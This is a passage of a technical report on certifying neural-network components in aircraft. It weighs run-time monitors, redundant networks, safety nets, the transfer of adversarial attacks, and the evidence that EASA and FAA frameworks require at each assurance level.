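Attack tests, proofs and statistics all concern the ML component itself. An applicant can instead argue that the component need not be robust because the rest of the system will contain its errors. Collins Aerospace argues in a 2020 set of slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it ensures that this does not affect safety. If that also holds against an attacker, the applicant can avoid most of the difficulties described so far.

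### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this method run-time assurance, because it limits the component's behaviour during flight instead of relying only on evidence gathered beforehand. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 proposal in which a simple, trusted controller stands by to take over from a better but less trustworthy one. The current standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. A system built to it works as follows:

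1. The "complex function", here the ML component, produces an output. Nobody has to have developed it to DO-178C.
2. An input manager checks the data that the other parts will use, for example by rejecting impossible values and comparing sensors with each other.
3. A safety monitor compares the component's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
4. If the threshold is crossed, a switch disconnects the component and connects a simple backup, called the recovery function.
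5. The monitor may reconnect the component once its output is acceptable again.

The trigger threshold lies inside an outer limit, beyond which the system has failed. The gap between them gives the backup time to work. The US Air Force's F-16 has a system of this kind, in which the pilot is the complex function. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

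The monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, all three must be level A if the function is level A. The method is therefore useful only when these parts are simple enough for ordinary software assurance.

F3269 also requires the designer to list the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The system is protected only in conditions that appear on both lists, and the designer must keep it from operating in any others. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones and warns against using it to excuse a poorly designed component.

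Monitors are attractive for adversarial robustness because they do not depend on the cause of an error. A monitor that catches a 20-metre steering error does so whether the cause is fog, a programming mistake or a painted board. F3269 is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the approval, which would help an applicant who has to retrain a network after a new attack appears.

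### A vision landing aid with two other sources

Suppose a network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the autopilot steers by that estimate. A satellite receiver and the instrument landing system (ILS), which uses radio beams from the ground, measure the same distance.

The camera estimate has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the satellite estimate 1.5 metres. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres. The designer sets the monitor's threshold at 10 metres, or four standard deviations. Ordinary errors push the difference past this threshold in about one comparison in 16,000.

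If someone lays out a marking that shifts the camera estimate by 20 metres, the two estimates disagree by about 20 metres, the monitor triggers, and the autopilot steers by the ILS instead. The aircraft stays on course even though the attack on the network fully succeeded.

A marking that shifts the estimate by 9 metres may go unnoticed. In a bad case, the camera is wrong by the full 10-metre threshold plus an unusually large satellite error of 4.5 metres, so the aircraft lands 14.5 metres off the centreline. If its outer wheels are 4.5 metres from its own centreline, those on the far side touch down 19 metres from the runway's centreline, which is on the pavement of a runway 45 metres wide but off one 30 metres wide. Protecting the narrower runway would require lowering the threshold to 6 metres. With ten independent comparisons per approach, the monitor would then raise a false alarm on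 about 15% of approaches, so it is more sensible to exclude narrow runways.

Timing also limits the protection. Where a runway has no ILS, the backup is a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. At 70 metres per second on a normal approach path, an aircraft descends about 3.7 metres each second. If the system takes three seconds to detect the disagreement and start the climb, and the aircraft sinks another 10 metres before it rises, the manoeuvre uses about 21 metres of height. Below that height, the designer needs a different backup or an argument that touching the runway during the go-around is safe.

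The check also depends on a reliable source for comparison, and jamming and forged signals have made satellite navigation unreliable in several regions. With only a camera and a satellite receiver, the monitor can detect a 20-metre disagreement but cannot identify which source is wrong. A working ILS provides a third source, so the monitor can use the two that agree. But an airline would value the camera most at runways with no ILS and poor satellite reception, where the monitor has nothing to compare it with. Under F3269 the landing aid could not operate there, so an applicant who wants approval for those landings needs evidence about the network itself.

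### How architecture lowers the assurance level

ARP4754B allows lower assurance levels when a failure condition can occur only if two independent items both go wrong. The reasoning is that separate teams working from separate designs are unlikely to make the same development error. An item still needs a higher level if its own failure would have worse effects. The table gives the main options.

| Failure condition | One item alone | Two independent items, unequal levels | Two independent items, equal levels |
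|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and at least C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and at least D | C and C |
| Major | C | C, and no fixed minimum | D and D |

*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, uses the last option in the bottom row. Their system reads airport signs and is level C because it could trigger automatic braking if an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. It contains two networks developed to level D and a monitor that passes on a sign only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place.

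The designers made the two networks as different as they reasonably could, with different architectures and programming languages, separate developers, and training pictures from two flight simulators. However, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, the monitor has to allow some disagreement between them. It accepts two outlines if their overlap is at least 32% of the area they cover together. Two boxes of the same size can meet that condition even when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

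In Issue 2, EASA says it will initially not accept ML constituents that contain items at level A or B, or allow levels to be lowered for items inside an ML constituent. Different constituents of the same system may have different levels, so approval of the sign reader in Europe could depend on whether its two networks count as one constituent or two. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules also initially limit how critical AI systems may be.

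EASA's Concept Paper allows an applicant who cannot fully meet the learning assurance objectives to add a monitor with a traditional backup, or to let the crew switch the function off (objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02). But EASA states that these measures cannot make up for gaps in information security. A backup may therefore compensate for limited evidence from adversarial tests under LM-13, but the applicant must still identify and address evasion attacks under the IS objectives.

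### Safety nets

Some guards check the network's answers in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, does this for two open-source research systems modelled on early prototypes of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family. HCAS gives turning advice and VCAS gives climb and descent advice. For both, a large lookup table defines the right advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters.

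The designers train small networks to imitate the table, then run them on every grid point. Wherever a network gives the wrong advice, they store the right advice in a much smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
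| Right without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

A full ACAS X table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. An inaccurate network does not make the system less correct, because the safety net grows to cover the network's errors.

The system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives an input that nobody has checked. This protects well against small changes that an attacker chooses to make to the input. The drawback is that advice is coarse between points, since HCAS has a grid step of 9 degrees in bearing and up to 8,000 feet in distance. The designers also assume that all aircraft broadcast their positions over ADS-B, a radio system that does not authenticate messages, so an attacker can still forge an encounter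 and make the system give the right advice for an aircraft that does not exist.

A safety net was possible in both applications because the table supplied every correct answer. This would be harder for the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system. The method fails altogether for a camera, because a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions and there is no table of which ones show a runway.

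An earlier guard for ACAS Xu avoids rounding. Its designers divided a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advice is consistent with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. The proved boxes are safe regions computed in advance, and they cover everything between the grid points. But the work covered only one pair of speeds and only encounters where the two aircraft are about to meet.

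*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a guard that needs no table because it checks each output against written safety rules and corrects any output that breaks one. With this guard, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy the rules that apply to them, including those for which verifiers had found counterexamples. The guard does not protect encounters that no rule covers. Following the rules or matching the table also does not prove that two aircraft will never collide. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats proving this as a separate problem and notes that nobody had yet solved it for the networks.

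### Why redundant networks may fail together

Aviation engineers have long known that separately developed systems can still fail together. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if the programs had failed independently.

Neural networks also have a problem called transfer, in which a change designed to fool one network often fools another that the attacker has never seen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports transfer between networks of different designs and between networks trained on different parts of the same dataset. Replacing the second network with an older kind of classifier, such as a decision tree, is not guaranteed to prevent this. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples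 across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adversarial inputs also transfer between such classifiers and neural networks.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2017) reports how often this happens. The researchers altered photographs to fool one of five image networks, then tested them on the other four. Depending on the pair, between 61% and 95% also fooled the second network. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time. The changes were several times larger than the 0.02 used for the toy detector, so the rates may be lower for subtler attacks. Nobody has published comparable figures for a pair of certified machine-learning components in aircraft, because no such pair exists.

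Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation for transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They found that models trained on the same task have decision boundaries that lie close together, and that harmful changes to an input form a large space, much of which the models share. They also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that the basic causes are still not well understood, which makes it hard for a designer to know which differences between networks would prevent transfer.

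In a fault tree, the chance that both networks miss a runway is

> P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has)

Suppose each network misses one runway in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same runway one time in a million. If the second network fails in 61% of the cases where the first does, both miss about six times in 10,000, or 610 times as often. Under attack, the first network's miss rate is close to 1, so the second network reduces the attacker's success rate only from near certainty to about 61%.

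The protection from using two networks depends as much on the kind of error as on the error rate. To make the sign reader report a false sign, an attacker needs both networks to report the same wrong sign in the same place, and such targeted errors seldom transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study that found no transfer of targeted errors between different architectures. To hide a real sign, the attacker only needs both networks to agree by reporting nothing. Two networks therefore defend reasonably well against false signs but poorly against missing ones. An attacker who prepares a change against several models at once will also succeed more often than Liu's single-model figures suggest.

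A certifier can ask for a measurement of the second factor in the formula. EASA already suggests checking that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. The sign reader's eight architecture requirements specify differences in design, data, hardware and staff, but none requires a count of the images that both networks get wrong. For adversarial robustness, that count should include attacks designed to fool both networks at once. A check based on different physics is more convincing than a second network, because a painted board that misleads every camera network on the aircraft does not affect an ILS signal.

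### Detectors of unusual inputs and the cost of false alarms

If no other sensor is available, the monitor can reject images that look unlike the training data. EASA expects systems to detect inputs from outside the ODD, which it considers fairly simple when the input is a few numbers and much harder when it is an image.

Such a detector is weak against an attacker who knows it is there. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs and got past all of them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows why this should be expected. It proves that a detector which reliably caught every harmful change of a given size could be turned into a very slow classifier that resisted changes half as large. Nobody knows how to build such a classifier for realistic images, so a certifier should doubt any claim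 to have such a detector. The detector is usually another learned component, and the applicant would have to attack it together with the network it guards.

A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms, which carry their own risks. With a 10-metre threshold and ten comparisons per approach, the landing aid's monitor would raise a false alarm about once in 1,600 approaches. A fleet that flies three million approaches a year would have about 1,900 false alarms, and if each led to a go-around, crews would have to make that many unnecessary climbs from low altitude. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that one in ten go-around reports recorded a potentially hazardous outcome. Under F3269, designers should therefore specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the component and its backup.

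An attacker may want to trigger the monitor's alarm. Fooling one of the sign reader's two networks is enough to make them disagree, and the monitor then suppresses the output. The crew loses the warning system but can see that it is invalid. This is acceptable where pilots can manage without the function, but much less so on an aircraft with no pilot.

F3269 requires both a monitor and a backup, but some perception tasks have only one of them. For example, if a camera network looks for vehicles and debris on the runway during an approach, the aircraft has a good backup because it can go around. It has no monitor, because neither the ILS nor the satellite receiver can detect a truck that the network has missed. Any second sensor that could see the truck would probably need a learned component to recognise it.

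People often fill this gap. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function. In the taxiing system that Pai analyses, a failure condition is rated only minor because the pilots also look for No Entry signs themselves. This argument is sound as long as the pilots keep looking, but it weakens if a reliable system leads them to stop. It does not apply to aircraft designed to fly without pilots.

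### Monitoring and action after approval

Two of EASA's objectives require the applicant to prepare for problems in service. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data the aircraft must record so that engineers can detect declining performance and check that the design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, the applicant sets the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests handling SA-03 like certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory periodic checks for hidden faults.

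The landing aid's monitor provides a suitable metric. Suppose each aircraft records one comparison between the camera and satellite positions per approach, and the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a month. Ordinary errors should produce a disagreement of more than 10 metres less than once a month on average. Five such disagreements in one month would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months, so the applicant could make five the threshold for an investigation. If all five came from one airport, engineers would look for a marking beside the runway or a source of false satellite signals. They would need the recorded pictures to tell which was the cause.

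Such data show attacks that have happened, but not published attack methods that nobody has used yet. This gap matters because, as mentioned earlier, EASA warns that the protection of an ML component may weaken unusually fast. EASA also wants organisations to have a process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

Under existing airworthiness rules, the company that holds the approval investigates the published attack and reports to EASA if it could create an unsafe condition. EASA then decides whether the condition is unsafe, what action is necessary and how soon. It may issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every affected aircraft.

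The discovery of an attack would not automatically lead to an airworthiness directive. EASA's guidance on the rule defines an unsafe condition by outcomes such as deaths or a large reduction in safety margins, but exempts events improbable enough to meet the certification limits. EASA will initially accept machine-learning components only up to level C. A failure at that level should cause only a significant reduction in safety margins, which does not meet the definition. An attack on an advisory runway detector might therefore lead only to a recommendation from the manufacturer. A directive becomes likely if the attack shows that the original safety assessment was wrong, for instance because the same attack can fool both a network and its monitor. The exemption for improbable events is hard to apply to attacks, since nobody can calculate how often someone will use a published one.

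Regulators and airlines can act quickly when the remedy is simple. In November 2025 EASA issued an emergency directive after Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, and airlines fixed most of them within days, largely by reverting to an earlier software version. Reverting may not help with a neural network, because an attack on the current version may well work on earlier ones too. Retraining and reverifying the network could take months. In the meantime, EASA could limit the landing aid to runways with a working ILS or order operators to switch it off, provided the approved design still allows the aircraft to land safely without it.

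## Trial certification projects and the evidence needed at each assurance level

Several teams have run trial certifications of neural networks without waiting for finished rules. Their networks got further through the existing process than one might expect, largely because, at least at the lower assurance levels, little of that process concerns what a network has learned.

### EASA, the FAA and Daedalean

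EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean carried out two joint projects on design assurance for neural networks, CoDANN I and II. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used the example of a system that guides an aircraft to the runway with a camera. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used the example of a system that detects other aircraft.

The first project produced the W-shaped process, which Cima and colleagues developed further in the second. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a peak in the middle, where the applicant checks the trained network before converting it for the aircraft:

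1. Write the requirements for the ML component.
2. Collect and label data that match the requirements.
3. Choose the type of network and the measures of success, then train it.
4. Evaluate the trained network on test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
5. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check that its performance has survived.
6. Confirm that the data were complete and representative, and that the team used them correctly.

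EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance on machine learning, and its current objectives cover much the same steps. None of the six steps is an adversarial attack test, but an applicant could add one at step 4 and repeat it at step 5, because converting the network can change which inputs fool it.

The public report on the second project has a section on inputs that differ from the training data but none devoted to adversarial inputs. This fits the projects' main concern, whether performance measured during development carries over to service. Neither project approved a product, and Cima and colleagues warn readers not to draw any expectations about future certification from the report.

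The FAA also worked with Daedalean on automatic landing for small aircraft and released a research report in 2022. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the report assesses the W-shaped process in practice. Both authorities have therefore examined the same process with the same company, which should help an applicant who wants approval from both. The applicant would still have to agree on a perturbation set and a pass mark with each authority.

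### Why a network can meet the level D objectives

The runway-sign classifier, whose two-network version appeared in the discussion of redundancy, began as an attempt to certify a network using only existing standards. Before building it, Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed each DO-178C objective for level D.

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements because its arithmetic is simple enough to turn straight into code. They base this on an example in DO-331, the supplement on model-based development. Nobody can trace a network's weights to higher requirements or show that tests cover everything the weights express. But neither problem prevents an applicant from meeting the level D objectives,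 because none of them concern low-level requirements or structural coverage.

The weights are numbers in a file, so an applicant could instead classify them as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for data that change the software's behaviour without changing its code. The applicant would then have to verify "all behavior of the Executable Object Code resulting from" that file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. Under the label used in the level D argument, the weights need almost no verification. That argument is legitimate because the standard deliberately requires little where failure has minor effects, but it allows a network to pass without anyone examining what it learned.

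One level D objective concerns robustness, but Dmitriev and colleagues propose to meet it with ordinary abnormal-range tests, so an applicant could satisfy every level D objective without testing the network against adversarial attacks.

### Building the sign reader at level D

The team then built the system. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes three uses for the same network. At level D, it reads signs aloud to the pilot. At level C, it warns the crew and applies the brakes if they do not react to an important sign. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, the level would be B or A, depending on the aircraft category.

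The network takes images of 128 by 128 pixels as input and must find at least 95% of the signs in them. The team took 500 images from a flight simulator and reserved 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test set.

The team considered eleven development and verification objectives and met eight of them, mostly through peer review and tests on an ordinary PC. They left out the other three, on software architecture, loading the code and compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because they judged these to be no different for a neural network than for other software.

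A certifier could fairly question the test result. The network at first did worse on the test pictures than on the pictures used for tuning, so the team studied its mistakes, corrected the data and retrained it until it passed. The final score therefore partly reflects adjustment to the test set. There are also too few real pictures to show that the network meets the requirement of missing no more than 5% of signs. Even if it had found every sign in 50 independent pictures, the rule of three would only show that it misses no more than about 6%.

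The robustness tests used poor light, poor visibility and objects with writing on them that were not signs, but no adversarial inputs. When a picture showed a sign in poor visibility, the network passed if it either found the sign or reported nothing. This rule is sensible for fog, because the system only has to work in clear conditions, but it would also pass a network that missed a sign because of an attack. An adversarial test needs a stricter rule, under which the network must find any sign that a pilot could still read.

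The tests also covered only the type and position of each sign. A separate text-recognition program reads the words, and an attacker who made that program read one taxiway letter as another would not need to fool the network.

### The level C version

For the level C version, with its two networks and a monitor, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 further objectives. By their count, the project met 14 directly. It covered four, including DO-178C's objective on robustness to low-level requirements, by testing the networks but not the code that would run on the aircraft. It justified the remaining five, including traceability and structural coverage, by the architecture.

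The architectural argument relies on each network to expose the other's errors, so it is weakest against attacks that transfer between them.

The project's most useful addition is a way to trace pictures to the dataset requirements. The team tagged each picture with the requirements it represents, so a reviewer can look up the pictures for a requirement such as "fog", or the requirements for a picture. The requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. These make 1,296 combinations, while the original simulator dataset has only 500 pictures. A chart can therefore show that the data include fog and dusk even if few pictures show both.

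The listed distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The requirements also do not mention stickers, dirt or other changes to the sign itself. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the analysis of stability and robustness, and the level A and B version, to future work.

### Approvals by December 2026

It is unclear whether any authority had approved a neural network for use on a civil aircraft by December 2026. None of the projects above ended in an approval. Daedalean was working with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring ML-based equipment to market, according to Cima and colleagues. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, described AI certification as "still in its infancy" and expected the first approval of more autonomous systems only in 2035. Neural networks have flown, for example in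 the flight controls of NASA's NF-15B research aircraft, but an experimental flight does not require the evidence that an airliner's equipment does.

EASA can approve a machine-learning system before the rules for such systems are finished. It considers its existing certification specifications adequate for systems that assist or cooperate with a pilot, if it adds suitable means of compliance. For the first applications, it expects to use special conditions and Certification Review Items, which it would prepare for each project from the Concept Paper. An applicant's detailed evidence is usually confidential, so the public might learn little from a first approval about how EASA dealt with adversarial inputs.

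The assurance level would also matter more than the approval itself. DO-178C has no objectives at level E, so a network whose failure has no safety effect could fly without evidence of robustness. At level D, as the sign reader shows, a network could fly after tests in poor light and fog. An approval would set a precedent for adversarial robustness only if the authority had asked for evidence of it.

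### How the requirements rise with the assurance level

EASA grades each objective in the Concept Paper by assurance level. Depending on the level, the applicant should satisfy the objective, should satisfy it with independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it. The grading covers the objectives on stability and robustness (LM-11 to LM-13) and on information security (IS-01 to IS-03). Some objectives also depend on the AI level, which EASA treats as largely separate from criticality because a component that only advises the pilot can still be safety-critical.

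The security objectives also depend on a second scale, the security assurance level, which runs from 1 to 3. At some of these levels, the authority and the applicant negotiate whether an objective applies. A low DAL therefore does not determine how much security evidence an applicant needs.

For now, the columns for levels A and B are theoretical, since neither EASA nor the first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 goes beyond level C. EASA explains that it has little experience with its own guidance and that some of the hardest objectives have no accepted means of compliance yet. Dmitriev and colleagues also got only as far as level C by adapting conventional processes, and they needed a second network to do so.

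The two documents differ on unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. The Concept Paper covers it, though the applicant must still label the test data. The first issue of the industry standard, ED-324, does not. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposed rules also cover it. An applicant who trained a monitor on unlabelled pictures to recognise unusual scenes could therefore follow EASA's guidance for it but not ED-324.

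None of these gradings specifies how an adversarial test should become stricter as the level rises. It is better to derive the perturbation set from the threat model at every level and require stronger evidence at higher levels than to require a level C component to withstand bigger changes than a level D one, because a vandal with a sticker can alter a sign just as easily whether the system reads it aloud or applies the brakes. A level D applicant might run known attacks itself, while a level C applicant would give an independent tester the weights and time to invent new ones. The threat model may still change with the function, since attackers have more reason to target an aircraft without a pilot.

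ARP4754B's rules on independent items also allow a network developed to level C or lower to contribute to a more critical function. To protect against attacks on the network, the safest item to pair it with is a conventional level A item that does not use the camera.

### Arguing from properties instead of a list

An applicant can also leave the list of objectives behind and argue directly that the component has the properties that make it safe. The FAA and NASA are considering three, called the Overarching Properties, as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit:

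- **Intent**: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what the people who need the system want.
- **Correctness**: the implementation does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant supports each claim with premises and each premise with evidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The report comes from a project for the FAA, but it is research, not FAA policy. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates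 and steers the aircraft. The team assumed level A to test the method on a hard case.

The premises for intent concern the requirements and the training data, and they address poisoning by requiring that the data contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The premises for correctness let engineers use a network's requirements to connect its robustness to the safety assessment. Innocuity is harder to show because engineers cannot identify which parts of a network the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the applicant to identify every way the network could contribute to harm, then to prevent or contain each one through a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

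Paul and colleagues list a robustness failure in which slight noise, tilt or stretching makes the network give a wrong position. The requirement meant to prevent it calls for training data that exercise "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations", which expressly excludes adversarial inputs. They leave the quality of the requirement itself for others to analyse.

Another requirement deals with errors that get through by having the flight management system announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A false line painted along the runway might shift all three estimates in the same direction without triggering the announcement, particularly if the cameras feed copies of the same network. The announcement also helps only if something can take over. A pilot on board could act on the warning, but without one the aircraft would go from incorrect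 steering to no steering, and the team's own hazard assessment rates both as catastrophic.

The example also has simpler gaps. The images come from a simulated camera on the right wing, although the design also needs networks for the nose and left wing. The network's error measure was more than four times as high at night as in the afternoon. These limitations are reasonable for a study of method, and the structure of the argument makes them easy to find because each one undermines a particular premise.

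The definition of correctness covers only "foreseeable operating conditions", which the project defines as all known normal and abnormal conditions in which people use the system. An applicant could argue that sabotage is not an operating condition, and a certifier could reply that a painted line is a known abnormal one. They should agree on whether the definition covers sabotage before the applicant writes any premises.

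In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence that could support such an argument. They define evidence as a product of the development work together with a factual statement that someone can verify. An applicant with a log of attacks on the sign reader would therefore have to add a statement such as "no change of up to 0.02 per pixel hid any of these 400 signs". A proof would support that statement much more strongly than a record of failed attacks.

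Agogino and colleagues include adversarial changes in local robustness and suggest verifying it with solvers like those used for ACAS Xu. They also ask developers to specify where robustness is necessary, which excludes the borders between classes. For the sign reader, one such border lies between a sign just close enough to read and one just too far away.

The document describes the kinds of evidence an applicant needs to collect, but leaves the amount required for a given assurance level to a future revision. The omission is understandable because, according to the document, performance measures for neural networks do not translate easily into safety targets.

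### Can certifiers judge such arguments consistently?

Applicants get equal treatment under a fixed list of objectives. Under DO-178C, two companies with level C software face the same 62 objectives, and an engineer at the authority can check them off. If each company writes its own argument, one certifier may accept a premise that another would reject, and a well-written argument may win approval while a better system is rejected because its argument is clumsy. Smaller authorities may also lack people who can judge an argument about neural networks.

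The reply is that a list still requires judgement but makes it harder to see. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct DO-178C's reasoning because the standard does not state it. EASA's list also gives little consistency for adversarial inputs, because LM-13 leaves the attacks and the pass mark to negotiation. With an explicit argument, two certifiers can at least see which premise they disagree about. Reviewers can also search systematically for reasons to doubt each premise. Paul and colleagues note that other researchers have tried this with three ML systems.

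Turning the evidence into a single score has a serious flaw, because good results in other areas can hide a failure in robustness to attack. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, rate a level D system that recognises vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They score each activity, combine the scores in a weighted average and call any total of 90 or more "Optimal Assurance". Their robustness tests include blur, noise and partly hidden vehicles but no adversarial scenarios. If robustness to attack carried a tenth of the weight, a system that failed every attack could still score 90. In an argument from properties, by contrast, the claim is unsupported if any premise fails, however good the rest of the evidence is.

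For adversarial robustness, the best approach is probably to combine existing standards with the property argument. Paul and colleagues already propose certifying the ordinary software and hardware around a network under existing standards and using the property argument for the network itself. An authority could make these arguments more consistent by publishing premises that each must contain, including what the perturbation set is, who attacked the network, and what knowledge the attackers had.

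### What a certifier could ask for at levels D, C and A

The table applies this to the three uses of the sign reader. The middle column comes from published guidance and standards, some of which is not binding. The right-hand column is inferred from the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence, and no authority has adopted it.

| Level and use | Published | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| D: reads signs aloud | DO-178C tests in normal and abnormal conditions; EASA's stability, robustness and security objectives, as graded for the level | White-box attacks on every test picture; a trial with printed stickers; at least 60 real signs from separate taxi runs; a way to switch the system off |
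| C: warns and brakes | DO-178C's level C objectives; two independent level D items under ARP4754B, though EASA may not accept them inside one ML constituent; checks that security protections work | An independent tester with the weights; attacks on both networks, the monitor and the text reader together; repeat attacks on the converted networks; proofs for small stickers; a count of shared errors |
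| A: taxis without a pilot | No route for the network itself under EASA's current guidance or the first issue of ED-324; under ARP4754B, a level A item beside an independent item of at least level C | A conventional level A function that stops the aircraft without using the camera; no authority for the network to cancel a stop |

At **level D**, the pilot can still see the sign, so a certifier has no strong reason to demand proofs. Detecting sixty signs without a miss would support the 95% requirement with 95% confidence, and a team could collect that data in a few days. White-box attacks on 150 test pictures would take hours of computing at most, and the network need not withstand all of them. The attacks would mainly show the applicant what sort of change hides a sign, and help the certifier judge whether the same network could ever be suitable for level C.

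**Level C** brings two dangers, missed signs and false ones. If a crew is about to cross a holding position without permission once in 10,000 flight hours, the system could fail to warn them one time in ten and still meet the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure. Thirty signs without a silent miss would be enough to show that. But if a sticker hides a sign from both networks, the system misses it every time and the rate at that sign rises to 10⁻⁴, so the attack tests matter far more here than the statistics.

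If the aircraft passes ten signs or similar objects per flight hour, and unwanted braking also counts as a major failure, the system may brake wrongly for at most one object in a million. Showing this directly takes three million objects without a false alarm. Using two networks does not reduce that number. If each reports a false sign once in 1,000 objects and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same object once in a million. But to show that the second network repeats at most one in 1,000 of the first one's false reports, a tester needs 3,000 of those reports, and collecting them also takes three million objects. A simulator could supply the objects if the certifier accepts its images as realistic.

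Full proofs are not feasible for this system because each image contains 49,152 colour values, but verifiers work better when very few pixels can change. A certifier could ask for proofs covering a small sticker at several positions on the sign, and accept attack tests for the rest.

At **level A**, no available evidence about the network would be enough, so the safety argument has to rest on the system's design. This is easier for taxiing than for flight because a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. A conventional program could store the position of every holding point at the airport and stop the aircraft at each one until it receives an authenticated clearance. The program would find the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial measurements, and stop the aircraft if they disagreed. The sign reader could add stops, for instance at a temporary sign that is missing from the map, but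 could not cancel any.

With this design, an attacker gains nothing by hiding a permanent sign, because the aircraft stops there anyway. A false sign can halt the aircraft, which is a nuisance on a taxiway but dangerous on a runway, so the design should ignore new stop commands from the network until the aircraft has left the runway. Hidden temporary signs remain a risk, so the applicant would need to show that missing one could not lead to a catastrophe, or require the airport to send every temporary closure to the aircraft as data. In either case, the level A evidence would concern maps, positions and clearances, which engineers already know how to assure.
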